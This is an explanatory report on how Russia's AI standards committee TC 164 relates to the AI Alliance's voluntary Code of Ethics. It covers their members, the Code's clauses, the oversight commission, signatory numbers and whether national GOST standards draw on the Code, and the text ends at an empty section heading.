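# Russia's TC 164 and the AI Alliance's Code of Ethics in AI

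## What are TC 164 and the AI Alliance, and who takes part in both?

Technical Committee 164 "Artificial Intelligence" (TC 164) prepares Russia's national standards for AI. It works under Rosstandart, the federal agency for technical regulation and metrology, which set it up in July 2019 and approves its standards. Sber, Yandex and four other large organisations founded the AI Alliance, an industry association, a few months later. On 26 October 2021 the Alliance launched the Code of Ethics in the field of Artificial Intelligence (the Code), a voluntary document limited to civilian AI. Companies, universities and public bodies have been signing it since.

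TC 164 is formally part of the state's system for making standards, while the Alliance is a private association with close ties to the government. Both draw on the same fairly small group of Russian AI companies and universities, so the Code's ideas could in principle have reached the standards through shared members or staff.

### The standards committee

The members of a Russian technical committee are organisations, which send representatives. Rosstandart's *Положение о техническом комитете по стандартизации «Судостроение» (ТК 005)* (2023), the charter of the shipbuilding committee, defines such a committee as a form of cooperation between interested organisations and executive authorities, so it is not a government department.

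Rosstandart created TC 164 by order no. 1732 of 25 July 2019, and the committee first met on 6 August. The slides for that meeting, TC 164's *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019), name Sergei Garbuk of HSE University in Moscow as chairman. RVC, a state venture company, ran the secretariat, and the responsible secretary, A. A. Lobunov, came from the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre.

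The same order also made TC 164 the Russian "mirror" of SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. TC 164 acts as the permanent national body in SC 42 and casts Russia's vote. In 2019 it modelled its working groups on SC 42's. SC 42 had groups on foundational standards, big data, trustworthiness and use cases. TC 164 set up groups on foundational standards, big data, the quality of AI systems and applied technologies, and added one on education. More than two years before the Code appeared, the foundational group's plan included a technical report on the ethical aspects of applied AI, due in December 2021.

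The layout did not last. The big data group grew from 15 organisations to 37 and became Subcommittee 02 "Data" in September 2020, as its head Yuri Hohlov (2020), in *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы*, recorded. In March 2022 the committee closed the remaining working groups to bring itself into line with the national rules for technical committees. That left three subcommittees, on healthcare, data and transport, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting* (2022). (The institute is a Moscow research organisation whose board Hohlov chairs.)

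By the end of 2022, TC 164 had 63 member organisations and Russia had 68 national AI standards, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*, which draws on the committee's annual report. In March 2024, Andrei Ignatiev of HSE, speaking at Lomonosov Moscow State University (2024), credited the committee with 76 standards, of which 43 were full national standards (GOST R) and 33 were preliminary (PNST).

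No comparable total for 2026 has been found, but the committee is still active. Two GOST R standards that it submitted, on the impact assessment of AI systems and on a taxonomy of their transparency, came into force on 1 May 2026. Tatiana Ershova (2026) reported in *Yuri Hohlov spoke at the IT&MM 2026 plenary session* that both are based on Russian translations of ISO/IEC standards from 2025.

Garbuk was still chairman in December 2025 and by then was also acting director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific information, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference* (2025). Olga Mironova was responsible secretary in March 2022, but Maria Penkova held the post by December of that year, according to the Russian Institute for Standardization (2022). Neither account names the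 secretary's employer, so it is unclear whether RVC still runs the secretariat.

### How a standard comes about, and whom it binds

TC 164 planned its standards in a long-term programme for 2021–2024, which it updated along the way, alongside Rosstandart's annual programme. An organisation writes the first version of a standard, puts it out for comment and revises it into a final version. The committee's members review and vote on that text, and Rosstandart approves it and sets the date it takes effect. The process can be slow. For a standard on security and privacy in big data systems, Hohlov listed a first version in September 2020, a final version in December 2021 and approval in December 2022.

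Members receive final drafts of standards and a deadline for reviewing them. Yakov Shpunt's *Стандарты для ИИ в финальной стадии* describes one round in which TC 164 released ten final drafts, seven of them on medical technologies, and asked for reviews by 11 May. It is harder to see how each member votes. At the March 2022 meeting, a representative of the company National Technologies proposed that the committee send members the records of votes on draft standards and adopt a procedure for membership applications. Presumably neither was routine at the time.

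The federal budget funded 46 of the 54 draft national standards that organisations prepared in 2022. Yandex, HSE, ITMO University, the software association RUSSOFT and five other organisations produced the remaining eight at their own expense.

Much like a GOST R, a PNST goes through expert review in a technical committee and then to Rosstandart. Rosstandart approves it only for a limited term, commonly three years, to gather experience with the text before making it permanent. When the term ends, the PNST can become the basis of a GOST R or lapse. A limited term suits a field where technology changes faster than standards, which helps explain why PNSTs made up over two fifths of the committee's output in 2024.

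Federal Law 162-FZ of 2015, on standardisation, makes the use of both kinds of standard voluntary as a general principle. A standard becomes binding when a law or regulation refers to it, a contract includes it, or a manufacturer publicly states that a product conforms to it. Defence products and a few other sensitive areas have separate rules. An AI developer who ignores a GOST R therefore usually breaks no law, and ignoring the Code breaks none either. Unlike the Code, though, a standard has a number and an official text that a ministry or a customer can write into a requirement.

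### The company association

Six organisations founded the Alliance in November 2019 at AI Journey, Sberbank's AI conference. TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance* listed them: Sberbank (now Sber), Yandex, Mail.ru Group (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), Russia's sovereign wealth fund. The Alliance later registered as an association, and its council first met in that form in late 2020, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020).

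"Private" needs some qualification here because Sberbank and RDIF are state-controlled. Both also had their own measures in an official AI roadmap that the Ministry of Economic Development was to coordinate, according to a Russian document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

According to AI Alliance Russia, the same six were members when the Code was signed. Five more companies joined in November 2022: the petrochemical group Sibur, the fertiliser maker Uralchem, the agricultural company Rusagro, the steelmaker Severstal and the property developer Samolet. All five use AI more than they sell it, so the Alliance became less dominated by technology firms. Its home page showed a row of member logos ending in "and others" (AI Alliance Russia, 2024), and no complete list for 2026 was found. Sber is clearly influential in the Alliance, since its first deputy chairman,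 Alexander Vedyakhin, chaired the supervisory board in July 2026, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026).

Regulation is one of the Alliance's five lines of work, along with education, communication, data and investment. It covers personal data law, concepts for regulating AI, ethics and "technical standardisation". In 2022 Andrei Neznamov, managing director of Sberbank's AI Regulation Center, headed the working group. The Alliance helped draft a law on public-private partnerships in AI, which the upper house of parliament passed in December 2022.

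The Alliance seems to use "standardisation" to mean something different from TC 164's work. In November 2022 Vedyakhin announced a plan for a library of reference metrics and benchmarks for machine-learning models. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance has announced its intentions to focus on the development* presented the plan as the Alliance's own new initiative. A year later the Alliance launched its first such system, for models in agriculture. Such benchmarks let companies compare models, but they are not national standards and do not need Rosstandart's approval.

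The Alliance also hosts the Commission, which oversees the Code's implementation. Signatories and their ethics officers created it on 30 May 2022. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* names ten members, apparently as of that autumn:

- Andrei Neznamov, the chairman, from Sberbank
- Alexander Krainov, from Yandex
- Elena Suragina, from MTS
- Anna Abramova, from MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university
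- Sergei Izrailit, from the Skolkovo Foundation
- Alexander Malakhov, from the Center for Strategic Research
- Vladimir Nelyub, from Bauman University
- Alexander Tormasov, from Innopolis University
- Yuri Lindre, from Skoltech
- Daria Chirva, from ITMO University

Three of the ten thus worked for Alliance members, and the chairman also ran the Alliance's working group on regulation.

### Organisations on both sides

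No full member list of TC 164 has turned up, either as an annex to a Rosstandart order or elsewhere. Any count of who takes part in both therefore relies on scattered reports of who drafted or reviewed standards or served as chair, and is a minimum. Drafting a standard is weaker evidence of taking part than holding a seat, since an organisation can draft one under a state contract. The Code's signatories are better documented. AI Alliance Russia's register of signatories as of October 2025, *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*, has entries numbered up to 453.

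At least eight organisations appear in both sets of records.

| Organisation | Part in TC 164's work | Part on the Code's side |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex | Drafted at its own expense, 2022 | Alliance founder, signatory, Commission member's employer |
| HSE University | Chairman's employer in 2019; drafts standards | Helped to write the Code; signatory |
| ITMO University | Drafted at its own expense, 2022 | Signatory, Commission member's employer |
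| RUSSOFT | Has an official representative; drafts and reviews | Signatory |
| Moscow diagnostics and telemedicine centre | Its deputy director was deputy chair of the healthcare subcommittee | Signatory |
| St Petersburg Polytechnic | Sits on the transport subcommittee | Signatory |
| Sechenov University | Drafted, 2022 | Signatory |
| AI Agency | Drafted, 2022 | Signatory |

RUSSOFT and St Petersburg Polytechnic are the clearest cases of formal participation. RUSSOFT's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* names the committee's chairman, Alexei Berezin, as the association's official representative in TC 164, and lists giving opinions on the drafts TC 164 sends out among the committee's tasks. St Petersburg Polytechnic's *Политех вошёл в состав ключевого подкомитета по стандартизации ИИ для транспорта* announces the university's admission to a subcommittee on AI standards for transport. The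 register of signatories has no joining dates, so some of the eight may have worked on standards well before they signed the Code.

Moscow State University hosts the data subcommittee and the Institute of the Information Society supplies its chairman, but neither is on the register. Of the Alliance's six founders, only Yandex appears as a drafter in TC 164's reported work. The committee's 2019 slides list Sberbank, another founder, as the lead organisation for the plan of the federal AI project, with which TC 164 meant to coordinate. This is a working contact, but it isn't evidence that Sberbank had a seat on the committee.

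The Alliance's companies may also influence national standards through other organisations. Alexander Telyashev reported in *В России создали национальный стандарт для синтетических данных* (August 2026) on a new PNST for synthetic data, meaning artificial data that imitates real records. The Big Data Association, whose members include Yandex, VK, Sber and MTS, had worked on it since early 2025 with a national centre for digital cryptography. Telyashev does not mention TC 164 or the Alliance, so crediting the standard to either would be a guess.

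HSE University has ties to both the Code and TC 164. It says its experts helped write the Code and its rector signed it. It also employed TC 164's chairman, Garbuk, and drafted PNST 840-2023, a standard on ethical subjects. But HSE's account of the Code's drafting names Ruslan Ibragimov, its director of legal research, as a participant and does not mention Garbuk. Ibragimov expected the Code's provisions to end up "both in technical standards and in legal regulation", but this forecast does not describe any arrangement with TC 164. HSE reported that Garbuk was still its director for research projects when TC 164 and RUSSOFT published joint white papers with an Indian partner on conformity assessment, the testing of AI systems against set requirements. VINITI, where he was acting director by December 2025, is not on the register of the Code's signatories.

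The link through RVC is weaker still. RVC has reportedly come under the management of RDIF, an Alliance founder. If so, and if RVC kept TC 164's secretariat after the change, an Alliance member would have overseen the secretariat, but neither condition is certain. RVC itself is not on the register, and a secretariat circulates drafts and organises votes, which is different from deciding what the standards contain.

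### People on both sides

No individual appears in the available records of both TC 164 and the Commission. Garbuk, the three responsible secretaries and the known subcommittee heads are not among the Commission's ten members or in its four working groups, which had several dozen participants from Sber, Yandex, MTS, VK and elsewhere. Neither are the representatives whom RUSSOFT and St Petersburg Polytechnic sent to TC 164. Yandex and ITMO had people on the Commission and also drafted standards, but the committee's reports do not identify the employees who did the drafting, who may have been the same people. The Commission's list is also four years old, and most of the representatives of TC 164's 63 member organisations are unnamed, so a shared member could easily have been missed.

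## What does the Code ask for, and what does it say about standards?

The Code consists of 23 ethical clauses in six groups, followed by a shorter section on joining and implementation. It does not mention TC 164, Rosstandart or any GOST, but it calls for several things that standards bodies usually supply, such as a method for assessing the risks of an AI system and a uniform way of measuring what systems can do.

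### How the Code came about

At the AI Journey conference in November 2019, President Vladimir Putin suggested that the profession and companies think about moral rules for how people and AI interact, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. In December 2020 he called for an internal ethical code for the field. The Alliance wrote the Code in 2021 with the Ministry of Economic Development and the federal government's Analytical Center, as TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* reported. About 500 experts took part, according to HSE University.

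All six Alliance members and large state companies such as Rosatom and Rostelecom signed the Code on 26 October 2021. HSE's list of the first signatories also includes the Kurchatov Institute, from which TC 164's responsible secretary had come in 2019. TASS reported that the Code would become part of the federal AI project and the national information-society strategy, so the companies' code was part of the state's plans from the start.

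Much of the Code's content is not specifically Russian. In a 2022 article, Leushina and Karpov found that most of its principles resemble points in the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency. This makes the Code's influence harder to trace, because a similar principle in a later GOST could have come from the Code, from UNESCO or from an ISO document.

### The principles, and the clauses a standard could test

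The clauses address "AI actors", the Code's term for anyone who takes part in the life cycle of an AI system. Shortened a little, the headings of the six groups are:

1. The main priority is to protect the interests and rights of people.
2. Those who create and use AI need to be aware of their responsibility.
3. Humans always answer for the consequences of using AI.
4. AI should serve its intended purpose, where it will benefit people.
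5. The interests of developing AI stand above those of competition.
6. Information about AI's capabilities and risks should be as transparent and truthful as possible.

The Code says actors "must" do some things and only recommends others. An organisation that joins agrees to follow the Code's "recommendations", so even a "must" is not legally binding.

Clause 3.1, on human supervision, is probably the easiest to turn into a test. Actors should ensure comprehensive human supervision of any AI system, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose, for example by recording people's significant decisions at every stage of the life cycle or keeping logs of the system's operation. Where reasonably applicable, a person should also be able to cancel or prevent socially and legally significant decisions by the system. An auditor can check whether a log and an override exist, but a standard would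 still have to define which decisions count as significant and when an override is "reasonably applicable". Clause 3.2 forbids actors to hand responsible moral choice over to a machine. RT reported that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko was still citing the Code on human responsibility in a lecture in September 2026.

The obligation on non-discrimination (clause 1.4) is narrower than its title suggests. Actors must take measures to make sure that the algorithms and datasets they use to group or classify people do not lead to *intentional* discrimination. A bias test compares a system's results across groups, so it cannot show what the developer intended. The clause also recommends methods and software that detect and prevent discrimination based on race, nationality, sex, political views, religion, age, social and economic status, or private life. A standard could develop this recommendation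 rather than the obligation. The clause does not count different rules for different groups of users as discrimination if the actor openly declares them.

Two clauses deal with risk. Clause 1.5 recommends that actors assess a system's possible risks at different stages of its life cycle, including its social consequences and its "humanitarian impact" on rights and freedoms, and monitor those risks over the long term. For critical applications, the Code welcomes an assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, but only "in special cases" and without harm to the developer's trade secrets. Under clause 2.1, the attention actors give to ethics should be proportional to the risk. The clause also recommends developing a risk assessment methodology, but the Code doesn't provide one, set risk levels or specify who should develop it. Either a national standard or a company manual could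 provide the methodology and risk levels.

Clause 2.9 would be the hardest for a laboratory to check. Its title is about controlling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable, but the text under it doesn't discuss this. It recommends that actors cooperate in finding and verifying information about ways of creating universal, or "strong", AI and in preventing the threats it could bring. It also places the use of "strong" AI under state control. Without a definition or threshold for "strong", nobody could certify that a system falls below it.

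Of the other clauses, 5.1 is closest to ordinary standards work. It recommends that developers compare systems using reliable information and a uniform method of measurement, which is also the purpose of the Alliance's benchmarks.

### What counts as "technical regulation"?

The preamble limits the Code to ethical aspects of AI that Russian legislation "and/or" acts of technical regulation do not currently regulate. The Code does not define "acts of technical regulation". Whether it can cover the same subject as a GOST R, which is voluntary by default, depends on what that term includes.

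Suppose TC 164 prepares a GOST R on testing credit-scoring models for bias. If a voluntary standard counts as an act of technical regulation, the Code stops covering this subject when the standard takes effect, and each new standard narrows the Code's scope further. If only mandatory rules count, clause 1.4 still applies alongside the standard, and a bank can follow both.

The Russian wording is some evidence that "technical regulation" in the scope clause does not include standards. In the text published by AI Alliance Russia, the scope clause refers to "акты технического регулирования" ("acts of technical regulation"). The clause on terminology uses a broader phrase, "нормативно-техническое регулирование" ("normative-technical regulation"), and the clause on AI actors mentions normative-technical documents and standards by name. The scope clause uses neither the broader phrase nor the word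 "standards". The English version, AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, loses the difference between the scope and terminology clauses because it uses "technical regulation" in both. It would also be odd to call a matter "regulated" by a document that companies may ignore.

The wide reading has some support. A state agency approves every GOST R, so each has an official decision behind it. And if the drafters meant only binding rules, the second phrase would add less, because "legislation" already covers a good part of them.

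But on the wide reading, a new voluntary standard would release signatories from a demand of the Code without obliging them to do anything in its place, and it is hard to see why the Alliance would have wanted this. The Alliance also hasn't acted as if standards displace the Code. It presented a separate ethics code for medicine in April 2025, even though TC 164 is busy in healthcare. The drafters did not apply the limit very strictly themselves. In clauses 1.3 and 2.6 of the first section, they told actors to obey existing law, including the law on personal data, even though existing law already regulates those matters.

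The narrow reading is therefore more likely, though the text does not prove it. "Currently" could mean October 2021, in which case no later standard removes a matter from the Code's scope, or it could mean whenever someone applies the Code. "And/or" also leaves it slightly unclear whether a matter falls outside the Code once either kind of rule covers it or only when both do, though the first reading is more natural.

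### Terms, authors and certificates

Clause 1.2 of the second section takes the Code's terms and definitions from legal acts, strategic planning documents and documents of normative-technical regulation in AI. The broader Russian phrase used here very probably includes national standards. If TC 164 defines a term, signatories should read the Code using that definition, which gives the committee some influence over the Code's meaning. The clause gives the Code no influence over the committee's definitions, and it sets no order of precedence for cases where a law and a standard define a word differently. In practice, the Commission also writes its own definitions. For its 2024 recommendations on digital imitations of people, it defined such an imitation as the result of modelling a person's appearance, voice or behaviour with AI.

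Clause 1.3 of the same section lists developers, customers, data suppliers and operators as AI actors. It also lists people who take part in regulating AI, and specifically names those who write normative-technical documents, requirements and standards. An engineer drafting a GOST R for TC 164 is therefore an AI actor. However, this links the Code to the standards only weakly. Joining is voluntary, so the principles apply only to standards writers whose organisations have signed, and the Code contains no instruction for signatories to write the principles into a standard.

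The Commission could not enforce such a duty at Rosstandart anyway, because Rosstandart is an executive agency. Under the Commission's rules, which AI Alliance Russia publishes, it does not consider how executive, legislative or judicial bodies, supervisory agencies or the Bank of Russia implement the Code.

The English version is misleading on certification. Clause 2.8 of the first section says actors may introduce voluntary certification of AI technologies against the "standards" established by Russian legislation and by the Code. The Russian word is "нормы", which means norms or rules and does not refer to GOST standards. The next sentence does contain the word "standards": actors may create certification and labelling systems that confirm "quality standards", but the drafters did not specify whose. A certification scheme could therefore use a GOST R standard, but the clause does not require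 one. Certifying a product against the Code itself would require criteria that the Code does not contain.

### Officers, the Commission and the register

Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, if possible on joining or within two months. The officer introduces the Code inside the organisation, is its contact on ethical questions and gives the Commission the information it needs, subject to confidentiality. Signatories can also set up internal ethics commissions for disputed questions. The Code gives a mild incentive to join, since others may take membership into account when they provide support measures or deal with an AI actor.

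The ethics officers meet at least once a year and elect the Commission for two-year terms. The most recent election recorded in AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024) and later announcements was in July 2024. The membership has changed since the 2022 list. In April 2026 it included the chairman of RUSSOFT's board and a department head at the Moscow diagnostics and telemedicine centre. Both organisations also take part in TC 164's work.

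The Commission admits signatories, and the Alliance, acting as the Commission's secretariat, keeps the public register. The Commission can ask signatories for information and propose that a separate Supervisory Board exclude an organisation for breaking the Code. The rules allow removal from the register for a violation or for a failure, confirmed by the Commission, to meet the Code's requirements. Anyone can send the Commission a question or an example of unethical AI use through its website.

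Most of the Commission's visible output is guidance. The drafters had recommended methods, manuals and checklists, and the Commission has since issued recommendations on self-driving cars, recommender systems, the transparency of algorithms and digital imitations. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) also lists declarations on generative AI, the export of AI technologies and general-purpose robots. A code for education followed in November 2025. Signatories should base their internal rules on it, and AI Alliance Russia provides for a review at least once a year.

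The longest of these documents is the AI Alliance's *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Commission presented at AI Journey that December. Edited by Andrei Neznamov, it covers 42 questions, from the use of personal data in training to whether a judge may use AI. For example, the opening chapter is about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable collision. It says developers should not program the car to rank lives, and should make it obey traffic rules and cause the least harm. It then gives recommendations, research, expert opinions and examples from practice. This is more useful to a developer than the Code's general principles, but the chapter doesn't set a pass mark or test procedure of the kind a technical standard would need.

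The book barely mentions national standards when describing its sources. The methodology chapter cites standards from the engineering association IEEE and two ISO/IEC documents. One is ISO/IEC TR 24368, an overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI, and the chapter adds that a "comparable Russian standard" was based on it. It does not give that standard's number or name the committee behind it. The first 286 entries in the list of sources include no GOST. The editors therefore knew of a Russian standard on AI ethics but evidently did not treat it as a main source. They also described its origin as international and did not connect it with the Code.

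### How many have signed, and what signing amounts to

The number of signatories grew from about 30 in late 2021 to more than 200 in 2023. It reached 820 on 18 September 2024, when 423 organisations joined at one ceremony, according to AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024). By June 2025 the total had passed 900, including over 80 foreign organisations, according to AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). The latest figure found, in a copy of the Commission's site stored in April 2026, is 1,294, which AI Alliance Russia does not break down by type of signatory.

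Signatories do not all make the same commitment. The September 2024 ceremony was the first to admit "associate" signatories, which joined through RUSSOFT and another industry association. Associates declare their adherence to the Code but take no part in the system of ethics officers or in the Commission's work. Just over half of the 820 signatories had joined that day, apparently most of them as associates. The October 2025 register may list only full signatories, which would explain why it stops at entry 453 when the Alliance was already counting more than 900. The Alliance does not confirm this, but the numbers roughly fit.

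On the day of the signing, Anna Serebryanikova, president of the Big Data Association, told TASS that companies and the government needed working processes as well as a declaration, and that without practical application the norms would hardly improve anyone's life. She still defended self-regulation as a stage before state regulation, partly because ethical norms are hard to turn into rigid rules. Her association had had its own code of data ethics since 2019.

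One of the Commission's working groups is supposed to develop criteria for judging whether signatories meet the Code's requirements and to assess how well the Code is working. The Commission must also prepare a yearly report on implementation for the Supervisory Board. No published copy of such a report has been found, so outsiders can count the signatories but can't use the report to check how many have changed the way they build or use AI.

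*Assessment of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence*, a survey from MGIMO, whose AI centre's director sits on the Commission, covers 80 IT companies in and around Moscow, with a focus on small and medium-sized firms. It found that 49% did not know the Code and 82.5% had no money for ethics in their budgets. The researchers reached the companies through newsletters, industry events and personal contacts, so the percentages do not represent Russian business as a whole. If anything, these firms should be more likely than most to have heard of the Code.

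## Have the Code's principles been carried into GOST standards?

No GOST found so far cites the Code. Most of the Russian standards on ethical subjects adapt ISO/IEC documents, and TC 164 had planned some of these standards before the Alliance wrote the Code. A draft standard on AI ethics in healthcare is the most likely exception, because its drafters had used the Code in an earlier text.

For each subject in the Code, there may be a GOST standard that draws on the Code, one that draws on another source, or no standard. A citation or a statement by the drafters would show that a standard draws on the Code. Similar content alone is not enough evidence, because the Code shares so many of its principles with international documents.

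A GOST could mention the Code without its catalogue entry showing it, but it is less likely that a GOST takes its main content from the Code and nobody involved has said so. Rosstandart's catalogue entries and the drafters' announcements usually name the document a standard is based on, and sometimes the other GOSTs it refers to, but they leave out the bibliography. A voluntary code would normally appear there, because Russian drafting rules reserve the list of normative references for standards and similar official documents.

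### Ethics in TC 164's plans before the Code

TC 164's slides from August 2019 list two items on ethics. One is a technical report planned by the foundational group. The slides list no drafter for it, and it is unclear whether anyone finished it. The other is TR 24368, SC 42's project for an overview of ethical and societal concerns, which the working group on quality listed without a date. The quality group also listed TR 24027, SC 42's project on bias.

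Both SC 42 projects later became Russian preliminary standards. The Code therefore can't be the reason TC 164 took up these subjects, though it could have affected how the drafters adapted the texts.

The same slides list a standard on ways of ensuring trust in AI, scheduled for December 2020, with a certification research institute as the drafter. This became GOST R 59276-2020, which predates the Code. According to the slides, the committee at the time considered a system trustworthy if it performed its task above a set threshold, for example no worse than a qualified human operator, and posed no unacceptable threat to users, third parties or the environment. The system had to meet both conditions, with a given probability, in all the circumstances in which people might use it.

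The slides list six kinds of risk, including ethical risks, economic risks and loss of control. TC 164 was thus treating ethics as one of several risks to manage so that people could trust a system. The Code starts from human rights and responsibility, which are harder to express as a threshold.

### Standards adapted from ISO/IEC documents

PNST 840-2023, an overview of ethical and societal aspects, is the closest Russia has to a general standard on AI ethics. HSE University drafted it from ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022, and it took effect on 1 January 2024, according to Rosstandart's catalogue entry, *ПНСТ 840-2023* (2023). It is very probably the "comparable Russian standard" that the Commission's White Paper mentions without a number.

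PNST 840 is a 50-page survey of principles, processes, methods and international standards, written for technologists, regulators, interest groups and the public. Its stated scope excludes promoting any particular set of values, as does that of the international document, according to ISO's description. PNST 840 is therefore unlikely to carry the Code's principles into the standards, because the Code does promote values. It is also an overview, so it contains no requirements for developers to comply with.

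The five GOSTs that PNST 840 refers to are all Russian versions of international standards. They cover human-centred design, social responsibility, risk management, information security and the governance of IT. The basic vocabulary is international too. Ignatiev's slides at Lomonosov Moscow State University give the same definition of ethical behaviour as ISO 26000, the standard on social responsibility: conduct that follows accepted principles of right or good behaviour in a given situation and agrees with international norms.

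HSE may have had some freedom to change the text of PNST 840. The standard's full designation puts the ISO/IEC number in brackets after the Russian one, which in Russian practice usually marks a modified version, not an identical one. HSE's experts had helped write the Code, so they could easily have added a reference to it. The catalogue entry shows no sign of one, but only the full text could rule it out.

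HSE also drafted the Russian standard on bias, PNST 839-2023, from ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021. Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 839-2023* (2023) describes methods for measuring and assessing bias, especially where AI helps to make decisions, at every phase from data collection to use. Clause 1.4 of the Code recommends methods of this kind. But if the drafters had started from the Code, they would probably have had to address its restriction to intentional discrimination.

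Both preliminary standards expire on 1 January 2027, and their catalogue entries name no replacement. SC 42's newer work could provide a successor to PNST 840. Ignatiev's slides from March 2024 listed a project for guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations, ISO/IEC TS 22443, with publication planned for August 2025. Guidance would be more useful to developers than an overview, but it would again come from an international source.

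The 2026 standard on transparency, GOST R 72515-2026, is likewise based on an international standard, ISO/IEC 12792:2025. Volgograd State University and the Institute of the Information Society prepared it, according to the institute's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026). The sixth group of the Code's principles also calls for transparency, but the announcement gives only the ISO/IEC standard as the source.

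### From clause 1.5 to an impact assessment

GOST R 72514-2026, on the impact assessment of AI systems, deals with almost the same subject as clause 1.5 of the Code, on risks and humanitarian impact. Comparing the two is therefore a good illustration of what a standard can add to a principle.

Suppose a company that has signed the Code builds a system for ranking job applicants. Clause 1.5 recommends that the company consider the consequences for applicants but doesn't specify when to do so, whom to ask or what to write down, so the company could follow the recommendation by holding one meeting without keeping minutes.

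The standard offers a procedure. In the international original, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the work runs roughly as follows, with the hiring details added here as an illustration:

1. The company sets up the process. It decides when to carry out assessments (before launch, say, and again after a major change in the data), who is responsible and who approves the result. It also sets thresholds for sensitive uses, and hiring would probably count as one.
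2. It describes the system: its purpose and intended uses, the data and their quality, the model, and the setting in which people will use it.
3. It identifies the people whom the system may affect. These include the applicants and the recruiters, and perhaps groups such as older applicants or people returning from parental leave.
4. It works out the likely benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse. A manager might, for example, use the ranking to decide which existing employees to dismiss.
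5. It records the measures it will take, reports the results, and reviews the assessment as the system or its use changes.

The Russian version has the same two main parts, one on the process and one on the documentation. Its five appendices include a taxonomy of harms and benefits, a template for an assessment, and advice on combining the assessment with others a company already carries out, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published*. Another appendix explains how to use the standard with GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, so a company that already has such a system can fit the assessments into it.

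The applicant-ranking company mainly gains a record of which groups it considered and who signed off, in case someone later asks why it launched the system. The company still decides for itself how much harm is acceptable. Clause 1.5 goes further by allowing for outside assessment of critical applications, whereas the standard is guidance for organisations that assess their own or their suppliers' systems.

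According to the institute's announcement, the standard is based on the institute's own translation of ISO/IEC 42005:2025. The announcement does not mention the Code. The standard's bibliography could still cite it, since the announcement does not list the entries, but the standard's structure comes from ISO/IEC. A company that followed the standard could do nearly everything the Code's clause 1.5 recommends without knowing about the Code.

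### Standards that Russia wrote itself

Drafters have limited room for Russian ideas when they adapt an ISO/IEC text, so the Code is more likely to have influenced standards that Russian experts wrote from scratch. Healthcare is the most promising place to look for these. *Implementation of artificial intelligence technologies in Russian healthcare* reports that Russia had approved 21 full and preliminary standards for AI in healthcare by the end of 2024.

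In March 2024 Ignatiev presented a draft standard, "Artificial intelligence systems in healthcare. Ethical aspects", prepared by the Moscow diagnostics and telemedicine centre. The draft's normative references were four GOSTs: two on the ethical assessment of research and innovation, GOST R 59276 on trust, and GOST R 59277 on the classification of AI systems. No final number, date or text has been found, so it is uncertain whether Rosstandart approved the standard.

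The draft's reference list shows no connection to the Code, but a few months earlier specialists from the same centre, with the developer of a medical AI system, had published 19 ethical principles that drew partly on it. In *Ethical principles of the development of artificial intelligence systems for healthcare*, Vasiliev, Gusev and colleagues (2023) named three sources: the Code, the code of professional ethics for Russian doctors, and guidance on AI in health from the World Health Organization (WHO). In the summer of 2023 they sent a first version to the members of TC 164's healthcare subcommittee, among others, and received 66 comments and suggestions. The subcommittee's members had therefore received a text based partly on the Code.

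One sentence links the principles to the draft standard. The fourth principle requires developers to involve medical workers who specialise in the kind of care that the system supports. Ignatiev's slides quote a nearly identical requirement from the draft, which repeats a long and rather awkward Russian phrase about the specialists almost word for word. Two drafters are unlikely to have come up with that phrase independently, and the same centre was behind both texts.

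This is the strongest sign that the Code's principles reached a GOST, but the shared requirement has no clear counterpart among the Code's 23 clauses, so it may well have come from the WHO guidance or the centre's own experience. The centre may also have been working on the standard already in 2023 and taken the sentence from it for its list of principles.

The other principles seem to draw only partly on the Code. According to the article, they cover matters that existing rules leave out or treat unclearly, which resembles the Code's scope. The ninth, on discrimination, is broader than the Code's clause 1.4 because it calls for developers to take all available measures against stigma and discrimination, whether or not it is intentional. Under the eighth, developers are to assess risks with models from national or international healthcare standards, so a text that drew on the Code relies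 on standards for this method.

GOST R 72484-2025, which sets out terms and a classification for healthcare AI, also contains ethical language. Slides from the Форум «Технологии ДИИ» (2026), a conference at Bauman University, quote its definition of trusted AI technologies as those that meet safety standards, follow principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics in their design, and rule out harm to people and their basic rights. This definition is consistent with the Code, but its wording seems to follow the national AI strategy, as President Putin amended it in February 2024, so state policy is the likelier source.

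A standard for AI toys that took effect on 1 September 2026 also has no international counterparts, according to Rosstandart, which makes it an exception to the usual route through ISO/IEC. *AI in a Child's Hands* (www1.ru, 2026) reported that the standard covers toys for children aged 1 to 14 and sets requirements for safety, data and parental control. The www1.ru report doesn't mention the Code or identify the committee that prepared the standard, so the standard's origin is unclear.

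### Could the Code have had influence without a citation?

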